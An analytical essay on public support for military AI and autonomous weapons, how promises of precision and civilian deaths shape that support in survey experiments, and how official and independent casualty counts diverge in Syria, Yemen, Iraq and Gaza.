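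Responsibility seems to have mattered even less. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for civilian deaths if the drone was autonomous, but they were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone. Forty-one per cent considered killing by a computer program less ethical than killing by a human pilot, and that belief did predict respondents' choices.

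When people explain why they oppose autonomous weapons, they cite principle more often than reliability. In a 2020 poll by the research company Ipsos, 66 per cent of opponents said that such weapons would cross a moral line, and 42 per cent worried about technical failures. In the 2026 nine-country survey, Americans agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, with an average score of 6.05 out of 7. Yet the same sample rated a defensive system that would make such decisions without human control at 4.31 for appropriateness, above the midpoint. Many people apparently endorse the rule in general but make exceptions for particular defensive systems.

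The experiment may also understate how many people hold firm principles, because respondents had to choose one of the two drones. Someone who thought it wrong to use either might well have chosen the one that would kill fewer civilians.

Rosendorf and colleagues recommend that campaigners against autonomous weapons combine arguments about errors with the moral case, because a campaign that relies on errors may succeed now but will lose its main argument if errors become rare. The moral case is weaker against AI decision-support systems, since a person still approves each target. Evidence of accuracy, or a convincing claim of it, should therefore be able to remove more of the opposition to these systems than to autonomous weapons.

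### What the polls ask

Polls on military AI appear to contradict one another, largely because the questions differ. In 2018, Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* described weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention, and found that 61 per cent of respondents opposed their use in war and 22 per cent supported it. Americans were opposed by 52 to 24 per cent, while Israelis split evenly at 41 per cent each. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports that when Ipsos polled 28 countries in December 2020, opposition was 62 per cent and support 21 per cent. Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign that commissioned the 2020 poll.

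In the 2018 poll, 60 per cent of Chinese respondents opposed autonomous weapons. In 2026, Chinese respondents rated the fully autonomous defence system at 4.98 out of 7. Opinion may have changed in eight years, but the 2018 wording, "lethal autonomous weapons systems in war", also sounds much worse than a system that defends against enemy units. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a Duck of Minerva blog post, Horowitz points out that people who dislike all weapons will say they oppose autonomous ones, and the pollster may wrongly attribute their answer to the autonomy.

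Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025 about developing AI weapons, rather than using them. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* reports that 48 per cent opposed developing "AI-enabled weapons for use in military conflicts" and 39 per cent supported it. Support rose to 53 per cent if another country was developing such weapons. "AI-enabled" could cover anything from a self-guiding drone to software that suggests targets, so respondents may have been judging quite different technologies.

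The 14-point increase is close to one from seven years earlier. *Adopting AI* (2023) cites a 2018 survey in which 30 per cent supported developing AI for warfare, rising to 45 per cent if adversaries were doing so. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *AI on the Battlefield*, confirmed the pattern with an experiment in a survey of 2,500 Americans. People became more supportive when they learned that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. So a government can win support for military AI by pointing to what other countries are doing, without mentioning accuracy.

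The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 American adults on 6–8 March 2026, a week into the war with Iran, for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Rocco (2026), in *New Poll*, reports that 75 per cent agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment rather than being left entirely to AI systems". A large majority was likely because the question contrasts an attractive phrase with an extreme alternative. The result is also little evidence of whether people accept AI selecting targets. The US and Israeli governments can both say that a person approves every target, and the poll doesn't show how many of the 75 per cent would count a 20-second check as meaningful judgment.

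### Choosing a weapon or accepting a strike

Rosendorf and colleagues' findings support the claim that once a commander has decided to attack, most Americans would prefer the weapon less likely to hit civilians, even if no human chooses the target. The results do not establish the paper's broader conclusion that if autonomous weapons prove better than human-operated ones at telling civilians from combatants, "the public will support them".

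As in the earlier drone experiments that made people pick an attack, respondents' choice of drone doesn't show whether they became more willing to support force. If 40 of every 100 respondents opposed attacking the camp, the survey would still have recorded a choice of drone from all 100, and the number choosing the autonomous drone could rise from 14 to 62 while those 40 still opposed the attack. The share of people who first answered "neither" in each version would be more informative, although some of them may have objected to drones rather than to the attack.

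The surveys and polls have a similar limitation. Respondents judged whether a use of AI was appropriate or whether their country should develop a weapon, not whether to start a conflict or carry out a particular strike. An earlier experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, described in PRCP's *Autonomous Weapons and Ethical Judgments*, came closer. It measured approval of military strikes that caused collateral damage, but it varied the weapon's autonomy, not its accuracy.

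Few experiments vary the accuracy of target-selection software and also let respondents reject the attack. A direct test would describe one air strike, with the same pilots, purpose and suspected militants in every version. Some respondents would read that analysts had found the target, and others that software had suggested it and an analyst had approved it. Within each group, the researchers would vary the stated chance that the target was wrong and let everyone oppose the strike. They could then compare high and low error rates to see how much precision matters to consent, and compare software with analysts at the same error rate to see whether AI makes a difference.

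A further version could replace the error rate with an official's assurance that the software is highly accurate, which is closer to what voters usually hear. In May 2026, Jungherr and colleagues listed experiments that vary the level of human oversight and the battlefield outcome among the work still to be done.

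## How civilian deaths change support after a promise of precision

Most experiments on precision tell respondents what a weapon can do and ask their opinion, but never tell them how the attack went. A government that wins support by promising precision leads people to expect few civilian deaths, and some of its strikes will kill civilians anyway. Walsh predicted that people would then react more harshly than if the government had promised less. If he is right, belief in precision makes people more willing to approve force at first, but makes that support harder to sustain after civilians are killed.

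### Why precision might make deaths harder to forgive

Walsh and Schulzke base the prediction on research into counterfactual thinking, which means comparing what happened with what might have happened instead. People judge an outcome against what they had in mind beforehand. Olympic silver medallists, for example, tend to be less satisfied than bronze medallists, because they think about the gold medal while bronze medallists think about winning nothing. Similarly, someone who expected a drone strike to kill no civilians would tend to compare any deaths with that better outcome and be less satisfied with the strike.

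People also look for the decision that would have prevented the harm, and some decisions are easier to imagine going differently. An unguided bomb can miss because of wind, cloud or a miscalculation, and nobody can control the weather. A drone crew may watch a target for hours and can cancel the strike if a civilian wanders into view, so if the civilian dies, it is easy to think that somebody should have cancelled it.

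AI targeting could raise expectations in the same way if people believe what officials say about it. It also adds decisions that could have gone differently, such as where to set the cut-off for treating someone as a target and how long to spend checking each name.

### An invented example

Suppose that the percentage of people who support a strike before it happens is

$$60 - 2E$$

where $E$ is the number of civilian deaths they expect. After the strike, when they know the actual number of deaths, $D$, support is

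$$60 - 2D - 3(D - E)$$

The term $2D$ is the drop in support that civilian deaths cause whatever people expected, and the last term is the further drop from deaths beyond the number they expected. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose a strike kills six civilians. If the government had led people to expect five deaths, support falls from 50 per cent before the strike to 45 per cent after it. If it had persuaded them to expect only one, support falls from 58 per cent to 33 per cent. The promise of precision therefore makes support 8 points higher before the strike but 12 points lower after it.

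Support would fall further after a promise of precision even without the penalty, because it starts higher. If we remove the last term, support falls from 58 to 48 per cent for the government that promised precision and from 50 to 48 per cent for the other. A steeper fall therefore shows that people punish a broken promise only if support also ends lower than it would have if the government had never made the promise.

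### Walsh's test

Walsh reported two experiments in a 2015 article in *Political Psychology*. One compared civilian deaths with other drawbacks of a strike, and seems to be the experiment with 1,248 Americans in which a likely failure reduced support less than the prospect of deaths did. Civilian deaths reduced support the most, which Walsh called "a real surprise". The comparison with American casualties is rough, because respondents read a figure of about 25 for soldiers but no figure for civilians.

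The other experiment tested the effect of expectations. Walsh and Schulzke's book describes what is almost certainly the same study, run online in the summer of 2013 with 731 American adults. Participants read that the United States was about to attack insurgent hideouts near farmers' houses in Pakistan, at no risk to Americans. In two versions, a drone or a piloted aircraft would fire missiles accurate enough to hit a single room, guided by cameras that showed when civilians were nearby, and only 3 per cent of the people killed in recent strikes had been civilians. In the other two, aircraft would drop bombs that might drift off course, and 35 or 50 per cent of those killed in similar attacks had been civilians.

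Respondents gave their opinion of the plan. All of them then learned that the attack had killed the insurgents' leaders and some nearby civilians, and they answered more questions.

| | Precise drone | Precise piloted aircraft | Bombs, 35% civilians | Bombs, 50% civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the plan (1 = strongly approve, 4 = strongly disapprove) | 2.36 | 2.32 | 3.01 | 3.14 |
| Surprise at the deaths (1 = very surprised, 5 = not at all) | 3.83 | 3.90 | 4.42 | 4.53 |
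| Change in satisfaction after the deaths (five-point scale) | −0.63 | −0.59 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Compensation for each victim's family (approximate) | $30,300 | $26,600 | $27,700 | $27,300 |
| Importance of an apology (1 = very important, 5 = not at all) | 1.87 | 1.79 | 1.98 | 2.06 |

Walsh and Schulzke treat the first row mainly as a check that respondents had understood the story. It is also some of the most direct evidence that a claim of precision makes people more willing to accept force. On average, people leaned slightly towards approval when the strike sounded precise and towards disapproval when it did not. Respondents were free to reject the attack, and no version put a pilot at risk, so concern for the crew can't explain the difference. Support was as high for the precise piloted aircraft as for the drone, which suggests that a similar claim could raise support for crewed jets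 whose targets came from software. But the experiment compared a detailed reassurance with an explicit warning. Outside the experiment, the alternative to a government's claim of precision is usually no claim at all, so the government would probably gain less support.

After the deaths, satisfaction fell by about 0.6 points among people who had read about precise weapons and hardly changed among the rest. Walsh had predicted this pattern, but it would also appear if the first group had simply started out more satisfied and so had further to fall. The book does not give the final level of satisfaction. If the groups differed in satisfaction beforehand about as much as they differed in approval, the gap was roughly 0.9 to 1.0 points on the five-point scale, and the deaths narrowed it by about 0.7 points. By this rough estimate, the people who had expected precision ended up about as satisfied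 as the others, or slightly more so, and the crossover in the invented example may not have happened.

Compensation is a better test, because respondents chose an amount only after learning of the deaths. Those who had read about the precise drone offered about $3,000 more per family than those who had read about the bombs, although all of them had read the same account of the outcome. This looks like a penalty for the promise of precision. All the groups offered more than the roughly $2,500 that the United States has typically paid. But people who had read about the equally precise piloted aircraft offered no more than those who had read about the bombs. Walsh and Schulzke suggest that even a remote risk to a crew makes people less willing to pay for civilian deaths. This explanation seems strained, since respondents had read that the insurgents could not hit the aircraft. For the apology,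 the effect was clearer for the piloted aircraft than for the drone. Because the two measures disagree, chance may account for some of the results.

The experiment could also understate the penalty. Even respondents who read about the precise drone were, on average, close to "not very surprised" by the deaths, because the story had warned them that civilians might die. Brennan's claim in 2011 that there had not been "a single collateral death" for nearly a year set a much stricter standard. Respondents also never learned how many civilians had died. Those who read that half of the dead in similar attacks were civilians may have imagined far more civilian deaths than those who read 3 per cent, and this difference would hide some of the extra anger about the precise strike.

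### When the attacker is unsure who the targets are

Another experiment in Walsh and Schulzke's book is relevant to AI target selection because it varied how well the attackers knew whom they were killing. The 1,713 respondents read about planned drone strikes on insurgent bases in Yemen. In half the stories, American intelligence had identified the insurgents and was confident that it could strike when no civilians were near. In the other half, intelligence had trouble identifying them and planned to strike people who appeared to be insurgents, "such as men of military age". The experiment also varied whether the group had attacked the United States or only Yemen, and whether the strikes would break international law.

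Among respondents who read nothing about the law, poor identification of the targets reduced the odds of a higher level of support by about 72 per cent when the group had attacked the United States. When the targets were well identified, the odds were about 43 per cent lower if the group had attacked only Yemen than if it had attacked the United States. Support fell in every version when respondents were clearly told that the strikes would violate international law, but in only two of the four comparisons when they were told that the strikes might violate it and that experts were divided. Real disputes about targeting usually involve this second, less certain kind of claim.

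Walsh and Schulzke take the result to mean that people expect the military to use a drone's capacity to spare civilians. They may be right, but every story involved drones, so the experiment can't show whether respondents would have been more forgiving of a cruder weapon. It does show that respondents cared a lot about whether the attackers had identified their targets.

Just Security's *Social Science Data on Public Reactions to Drone Strikes and Civilian Casualties* summarises an experiment by Sarah Kreps that found something similar. When she asked only about drone strikes on terrorists, 52 per cent approved. Approval was 29 per cent among people who read that the government's definition of a terrorist might be too broad, so that more civilians might have died than it reported. It was 27 per cent among those who read that strikes often killed civilians as collateral damage and that the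 reported figures might be too low. Doubt about who counted as a target reduced support almost as much as harm to bystanders did. This matters for software such as Lavender, whose critics object largely to how it labels people.

People may object less to a strike when nobody can say who the victim was. In *What I don't know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch asked 2,204 people in five experiments whether a military pilot should bomb a dangerous enemy target if the bomb would also kill a bystander. Few endorsed the bombing when the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many did when the bystander's identity was unknown. A government that leaves the dead unidentified might therefore avoid part of the reaction Walsh expected, even if everybody knows the strike killed someone.

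### How much the number of deaths matters

Johns and Davies (2019), in *Civilian Casualties and Public Support for Military Action*, measured how much civilian deaths affect support, using larger and more representative samples than Walsh had. In early 2010 they ran two experiments with about 2,000 Americans and 2,600 Britons, and two more in Britain alone. None of the experiments varied how precise the weapons were, so the results don't show whether unexpected deaths reduce support more than expected ones.

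In one of the survey's scenarios, an attack on Iran's nuclear programme, respondents read that air strikes would kill 50, 500, 5,000 or 50,000 civilians and set the programme back by one or ten years. The table gives the change in average support, in points on the response scale.

| Change in the scenario | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 500 deaths instead of 50 | −0.24 | −0.20 |
| 5,000 deaths instead of 50 | −0.27 | −0.29 |
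| 50,000 deaths instead of 50 | −0.36 | −0.52 |
| Ten-year delay instead of one-year delay | +0.17 | +0.27 |

Deaths reduced support in both countries, but not in proportion to their number. Among Americans, the first 450 additional deaths reduced support two-thirds as much as 49,950 did. The invented example unrealistically gives every death the same weight. Promises of precision concern low death tolls, where small differences may matter most. But when Johns and Davies described a strike on an unnamed country's weapons facilities, support among Britons was almost the same whether the description mentioned 100 civilian deaths or didn't mention deaths. Some people may expect a certain number of civilian deaths in any war.

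Johns and Davies suspected that Walsh found such a large effect partly because his story called the civilians innocent. But in the Iranian scenario, Britons reacted no more strongly on average to "innocent people, many women and children" than to "civilians".

In another of the British experiments, respondents read a newspaper report of a British air strike that had already killed either 10 or 100 civilians. The report described one of the dead, a man, a woman or a two-year-old child, sometimes with a photograph. Respondents thought the strike less justified if it had killed 100 people, but the choice of victim and the photograph had no significant effect on that judgment. They felt more uncomfortable if the report described a woman instead of a man, but the death toll had no significant effect on their discomfort. People who saw a photograph of the victim lying injured were no more uncomfortable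 than people who saw no photograph, and those who saw the victim in good health were slightly less uncomfortable.

Polls that state the moral choice more bluntly find much stronger opposition. The 2019 YouGov survey described by OpenGlobalRights covered 2,000 American adults and another 1,000 people who had voted for Donald Trump in the 2016 primaries. Respondents read that air strikes protected American lives but also killed some civilians. They then read the statement, "The US should not use airstrikes if it means killing innocent civilians". Almost two-thirds of the general sample agreed with it, but only 26 per cent of the early Trump voters did.

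The survey had no version without civilian deaths, so it can't show how much support the deaths removed. The statement also didn't specify the number of deaths or the target. A randomised test of arguments on the Trump voters was more informative. They were 12 points more likely to oppose such strikes after reading that military leaders opposed them, compared with 4 points for human rights organisations and 5 for a reminder about international norms. Military leaders, who are best placed to reassure voters about precision, may also be the most able to change their minds about it.

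In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) compared how deaths, the choice of weapon and the chance of success affect approval of military strikes. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 Americans to each judge 20 hypothetical US strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory. Each strike would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people, had a 65 or 95 per cent chance of success, and used one of a range of weapons, from cyber attacks to nuclear bombs. Respondents approved of 31.5 per cent of the strikes with the fewest deaths and 16.3 per cent of those with the most. The higher chance of success raised approval from 19.8 to 26.5 per cent. In the main model, using a nuclear weapon instead of a conventional one lowered approval by 0.91 points on a five-point scale and a massive death toll lowered it by 0.57, although the researchers call deaths the strongest influence in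 their summary.

Consistent with Walsh's theory, raising the toll from some deaths to a massive number lowered approval of a conventional strike by about 0.72 points, but of a nuclear strike by only 0.30. Allison and colleagues suggest that people already assume a nuclear weapon will kill a great many, so they learn less from the stated toll. The same reasoning implies that deaths should reduce approval most for a weapon with a reputation for sparing people. Approval did fall slightly more for cyber attacks than for conventional strikes, though that difference could be due to chance. A simpler explanation for the nuclear result is that approval started at about 1.8 on a scale with a minimum of 1, so it had little room to fall. The stories also described the dead as "people", and some respondents may have pictured workers making weapons for the enemy rather than bystanders.

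These studies suggest that civilian deaths consistently reduce support, but how much depends heavily on the question. Johns and Davies reasonably object that mentioning deaths in the question gives respondents an argument against the strike. However, a news report after a real strike does the same, so surveys that mention deaths may be a fair guide to people's first reaction, though not to how long it lasts.

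### What can offset the deaths

People may support a strike despite civilian deaths because it is likely to work, because the enemy is dangerous, or because they care less about the victims. Any of these could raise overall support while each death still reduces it by the same amount, or could make each death reduce support by less. The second effect would weaken Walsh's argument more.

Most of the evidence suggests that greater effectiveness raises support for a strike by about the same amount whether few or many civilians die. Johns and Davies found that Americans and Britons were more supportive of strikes on Iran that would delay the programme for longer, but that civilian deaths reduced support by about as much whether the delay was long or short. Allison and colleagues found that a high chance of success made respondents 8.7 points more likely to favour a strike with few deaths and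 9.3 points more likely to favour one with a massive number. When respondents had to choose between sparing lives and a better chance of success, they usually spared lives. They were 23.1 points more likely to pick a strike with few deaths and a moderate chance of success than one with a massive number of deaths and a high chance.

The evidence on threat is less consistent. In Walsh and Schulzke's Yemen experiment, people were more supportive if the insurgents had attacked the United States, but poor identification reduced support at least as much as it did when the group had attacked only Yemen. In the British poll of 2013, civilian deaths reduced support for a strike much less if it would stop an imminent attack on Britain. Only the Yemen result comes from a randomised experiment. However, an imminent attack is a stronger justification than a past one, and people who feel in immediate danger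 may well care less about how carefully their government aims.

Americans in Johns and Davies's study were considerably readier to bomb a Muslim country than a Christian one, but higher death tolls reduced support by similar amounts in both cases. By the paper's estimates, they were about as willing to bomb a Muslim country with 3,000 civilian deaths as a Christian country with no deaths mentioned. An earlier experiment by the political scientist Christopher Gelpi and his colleagues, which Johns and Davies cite, likewise found that North and South Korean civilian deaths reduced Americans' support by the same margin.

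The difference is clearer between deaths of foreign civilians and deaths of one's own soldiers. In the last of Johns and Davies's experiments, Britons reacted the same way to 5 or 10 deaths whether the dead were British troops or foreign civilians. As the toll rose towards 5,000, support fell a little more than half as fast for civilian deaths as for military ones, although the evidence for that difference is fairly weak. Attitudes to foreigners may matter too. In the YouGov survey, people who most wanted to restrict immigration were 25 points more supportive of strikes that killed civilians than people with the opposite views, even after the researchers adjusted for party and other characteristics. For them, a promise of precision may never have been an important reason to support a strike, so breaking it would change little.

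### Accidents and intentions

Stephen Roblin's Cornell dissertation, summarised in Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon?*, examines whether support for force depends on why civilians died. In six survey experiments, two with nationally representative samples, Roblin described civilian deaths as accidental, foreseeable or intended. Support was lower when the deaths were foreseeable than when they were accidental, and lowest when they were intended. Respondents were still concerned about civilians when the strike was effective, but they reacted less strongly to the deaths, which differs from what Johns and Davies found.

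Roblin argues that people make these judgments by moral instinct, not because they have absorbed the laws of war. Two episodes from America's wars in Iraq fit his account. In 1991 US aircraft bombed a shelter in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad and killed several hundred civilians, many of them children. According to Johns and Davies, 92 per cent of Americans in one poll had heard about it, yet support for the war did not fall. Officials maintained that the building was a command post, so the public could regard the deaths as a mistake. In 2004 support for the Iraq war dropped sharply when photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, which nobody could call an accident. Two cases can't settle the matter, and support for the 1991 war was strong for other reasons.

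Precision could affect which of Roblin's categories people choose. If a missile can hit a single room, people may doubt that it hit the wrong house by chance. Allison and colleagues cite research by Traven and others that found Americans tend to think high collateral damage is intentional, and support the strikes less as a result. A reputation for accuracy might strengthen that suspicion. This would be a separate cause of the backlash Walsh predicted, because people would be angry about what they saw as a choice, as well as disappointed by the result.

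On the other hand, people who trust the military may see each death as a rare exception to a careful system. Walsh and Schulzke discuss a study by Eric Larson and Bogdan Savych, who thought Americans tolerate civilian deaths because they believe commanders already do what they can to prevent them. Belief in precision could support either reaction, depending on whether people believe the explanation officials give after the strike.

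### Who takes the blame

Outside oversight may protect a government from blame. Paul Lushenko's *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022) observes that people seem to regard French drone strikes in Africa as more legitimate than American ones, although both countries use the same type of drone against the same threat and both kill civilians. In a survey experiment in March 2021, Lushenko varied why a country used drones and who constrained it. The strikes were either tactical, supporting limited military aims such as defending troops in a declared war zone, or strategic, forming part of a wider campaign to defeat an enemy, often outside such zones. The constraints to protect civilians were either unilateral, like Obama's near-certainty rule, or multilateral.

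Lushenko found that people saw strikes as more legitimate when the country carrying them out appeared to be under more outside control. If it used drones tactically and accepted multilateral constraint, the public could absolve it of all moral blame for civilian deaths. This is a serious exception to Walsh's prediction, because a country that accepts outside rules also gives people reason to expect care. Perhaps people treat the rules as proof that the country tried to be careful, and so see the deaths as accidents. This may not explain the difference between France and the United States, since French strikes also received 60 per cent less media coverage.

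AI complicates the question of blame because responsibility could fall on the people who built the software and set its cut-off, as well as on the officers who approved the strike. Most Americans in research by Rosendorf and colleagues expected autonomous drones to make legal accountability harder, but this does not show whom people would blame after a particular mistake. The experiments by Walsh, by Johns and Davies, and by Allison and colleagues do not show this either, because they did not vary whether a person or a program had chosen the target.

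Roblin's results suggest that support would depend largely on how people understood the error. A government could describe a wrong identification as a malfunction, like a bomb that drifts off course, and the public might accept it as an accident. That defence is weaker if officials knew the error rate beforehand. +972 Magazine's sources said that one name in ten on Lavender's lists was likely to be wrong. An officer who approves such a list can foresee that it will contain mistakes, even without knowing which names they are. If people judge the resulting deaths as they judged the foreseeable ones in Roblin's experiments, a government that had published its error rate would lose more support after a mistake than one that had only said its strikes were precise.

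## How civilian deaths are counted and disputed

A government that promised precise strikes can lose support for breaking that promise only if people learn that civilians died. They usually learn this from one of two kinds of count. Armed forces check reports of harm against their own strike logs and video, and decide whether each report is credible. Outside groups document deaths incident by incident from witnesses, local media, images and official statements, a practice called casualty recording. For the same war, the outside total is often five or six times the official one.

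### One van, two records

Both kinds of investigator examined the October 2019 strike near Barisha, Syria, on a van that Maven had detected during the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The strike killed two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off the right hand of their passenger, Barakat Ahmad Barakat.

The US military finished its assessment in June 2020 and kept it secret until the broadcaster NPR sued. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) describes what the reviewers relied on. At 11.26 p.m. troops saw the van near an intersection where they had just been fighting. It turned towards Baghdadi's compound, with American soldiers 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres. At 11.27 an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of it. When the van kept going, the aircraft hit it, then fired again at the men as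 they ran. The reviewers concluded that the men had shown hostile intent by ignoring the warning. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles an hour the driver would have had two or three seconds to react.

A pilot saw a second explosion and took it to mean the van carried weapons, but the reviewers could not establish what had exploded. They apparently did not contact Barakat, and the file contains no sign that anyone visited the site. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex giving the grounds for calling the men enemy fighters, "if the existing intelligence so supports". US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, later found no record of such an annex. Ryan Goodman, a former Pentagon legal adviser, told NPR that the review concentrated on whether the troops had acted reasonably given what they knew. Troops can act reasonably and still kill civilians, so that does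 not settle who the dead were.

The monitoring group Airwars works from published reports. According to its *Source library explanatory note*, researchers archive every source they find on a strike under one event code. Specialists then summarise what happened, map the location if they can, and record a range for the number of dead and injured. For Barisha, the group gives coordinates, the cousins' names and ages, Barakat's story and the military's denial.

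This method has weaknesses too, because casualty recorders inherit the mistakes in the reports they collect and can't watch the strike video. The Airwars entry lists up to nine civilians reportedly killed in the raid, including two women and three children. American officials said that members of Baghdadi's family died when he or they set off explosive vests, so the nine may include people American forces didn't kill. The entry also gives Barakat's age as 45, though he was about 35.

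Barakat's account is stronger on the published evidence. The military withdrew its early suggestion that someone in the van had fired on its helicopters, and a charity that supports Barakat has receipts showing that he was transporting olives to a press in the days before the strike. The Pentagon agreed in 2023 to look at the case again, but according to Shabibi it never released the result. The official total therefore includes no civilians from the van, while a count based on Barakat's account would include two dead and one injured.

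### Rules that change the total

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, counts civilian casualties if it concludes that they "more likely than not" occurred. According to its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, reviewers first need a date, a time, a specific location and some indication that the United States was responsible. If they can't match a reported casualty to an American operation, they may end the review.

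A threshold like this can make a total too low or too high. Suppose reviewers examine 20 strikes and think that each has a 40 per cent chance of having killed three civilians. The best estimate is 24 deaths, but no strike passes the threshold, so the official total is zero. If the chance were 60 per cent, the best estimate would be 36 deaths and the official total would be 60. Official counts come out low because reviewers seldom have, or seldom accept, enough evidence to pass the threshold.

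Military reviewers may reject evidence that outsiders find persuasive. In assessing the Baghdadi raid at Barisha, Syria, reviewers gave less weight to photographs of a burnt van because the files lacked metadata, which records when and where a picture was taken. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, by an Airwars staff member, points out that WhatsApp and Facebook remove metadata automatically. Airwars had found no mention of metadata in 93 earlier requests for information from the US-led coalition against the Islamic State.

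That coalition also rejected many reports at the first stage. Airwars examined 70 cases in which the initial form was a series of yes/no boxes, and one "no" made a report "non-credible" (Responsible Statecraft, 2022). Reviewers took any further step in only seven. In at least 18, they rejected the report before Airwars had answered their questions about it.

Counts of civilian deaths depend as much on the definition of a civilian as on the evidence. The Department of War excludes anyone who has lost civilian protection by taking part in hostilities. This is consistent with the law of war, but it also means that civilians wrongly identified as taking part are not counted. The definition can reduce a total to zero. In 2025 US forces began attacking people they called narco-terrorists in the waters around Latin America, and the department reported no civilian casualties anywhere in that region.

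Men are the hardest victims to classify. A US strike near El Burr, in Somalia, on 1 April 2018 killed a woman and a child, and Airwars notes that US Africa Command denied any civilian deaths for a year before admitting those two. Airwars recorded two to four civilian deaths and named a woman, a child and two men, so its lower figure apparently excluded the men. In 2025 the command reassessed the strike, using new methods to examine the footage and interviewing more people, and accepted a third civilian death, a teenage boy.

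Military and outside counts of civilian deaths can be close when both accept that an incident happened. In the US campaign against Yemen's Houthi movement in 2025, the Department of War accepted five deaths in a strike on Sanaa and 80 at the port of Ras Isa. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) lists three or four deaths in Sanaa and at least 84 at Ras Isa. Across the whole campaign, however, Airwars counted at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents, while the department had accepted 153 deaths in three incidents and was still assessing 15 others. Most of the gap therefore comes from incidents that the department had not accepted.

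Even an accepted death toll can be unclear. The table in the department's report lists 68 killed and 47 injured at a third Yemeni site, near Saada, but the report's text says 47 killed and 68 injured. If the text is right, the total killed in Yemen falls from 153 to 132.

### The CIA's drones

On 1 July 2016 the Obama administration released its first total for drone and other counterterrorism strikes outside the main war zones. It said 473 strikes from 2009 to 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 civilians. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 380 to 801 civilian deaths over the same years. Using the official number of strikes, that is one civilian death for every four to seven strikes by the government's count, and roughly one or two per strike by the Bureau's.

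The administration said it had intelligence unavailable to outsiders and that militants spread false reports of civilian deaths. It also denied counting every man of military age near a target as a combatant. The Bureau's figures depended heavily on press reports from places that few independent journalists could reach, and local officials or militant spokesmen might have had reasons to mislabel the dead. But the government gave no dates, places or incidents, so, as Airwars complains, nobody could check its total against individual strikes. It also combined the CIA's strikes with the military's, which hid the CIA's record.

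The release was more candid than Brennan's 2011 denial of any recent civilian deaths. Still, a voter who accepted either official figure instead of the Bureau's would have believed strikes were far more precise.

### The air war against the Islamic State

The coalition that bombed the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria has accepted killing 1,417 civilians, while Airwars estimates at least 8,300. Both figures cover years of bombing in crowded cities. (An earlier comparison, which OpenGlobalRights reproduced in 2019, set Airwars' range of 7,745 to 12,561 deaths since 2014 against a Pentagon figure of 120. The Pentagon's number covered 2018 alone, so the two were never measures of the same thing.)

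Stephen Townsend, the American general who commanded the campaign in 2017, wrote that Airwars' claims were "often unsupported by fact" and helped the Islamic State keep control of civilians. Somaliland Current's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* quotes his complaint and his insistence that the coalition assessed reports in detail. Airwars works mainly from published sources, so his objection to its evidence deserved an answer.

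For *The Uncounted* (2017), a *New York Times* investigation, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq and compared what they found with the coalition's records. They reported that one strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Their sample came from a few areas and may not represent the whole campaign. But they chose the areas first and then checked every strike there, which avoids the main bias in counts that start from reported deaths.

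Khan later obtained more than 1,300 of the military's own assessments, which the newspaper published in 2021. The military blamed misidentification for about 4 per cent of the cases in which it had acknowledged civilian casualties. At the sites Khan visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents and nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The reviews therefore chiefly missed the kind of error that targeting software is supposed to prevent. A Central Command spokesman replied that mistakes happen even with the best technology and that the military tries to learn from them.

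### Gaza

The dispute over Gaza is mostly about how many of the dead were civilians. Gaza's health ministry, which answers to the Hamas-run government, counts deaths but does not separate fighters from civilians. By May 2025 its total was about 53,000. Israeli officials had said publicly that their forces had killed around 20,000 fighters. If both figures were right, about 62 per cent of the dead were civilians.

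In August 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported on a classified Israeli intelligence database that in May had listed 8,900 named members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad as dead or probably dead. Based on that count and the Gaza health ministry's total, 17 per cent of the dead were fighters and 83 per cent were civilians. The IDF told the *Guardian* that the figures were incorrect and did not reflect the data in its systems, but it did not say which figures were wrong or provide others.

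The 83 per cent figure is an estimate from two incomplete lists. The database would miss any fighter Israel killed without learning his name, which would make the civilian share too high. The ministry's count left out many bodies still under rubble, and if most of those were civilians, the share would be too low. The number of fighters on the database also depends on how a member is defined, a problem that Lavender's critics have raised. Still, Israel's public claim exceeds its internal list by 11,000 dead fighters. Israel could settle much of the argument by publishing how it reached the larger number.

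### Drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan

None of these totals can show whether a supposedly precise weapon kills fewer civilians than another would have. Larry Lewis, an analyst who advised the US military, came closer by using classified data to compare air attacks by drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. Drone strikes were about ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict, whose director wrote up the finding with Lewis. The Center's statement appears in Law in Action's *Civilian Deaths from Drone Strikes*. Ackerman (2013), in *US drone strikes more deadly to Afghan civilians than manned aircraft*, reported the finding as ten times more casualties, which could be misread as a comparison of totals.

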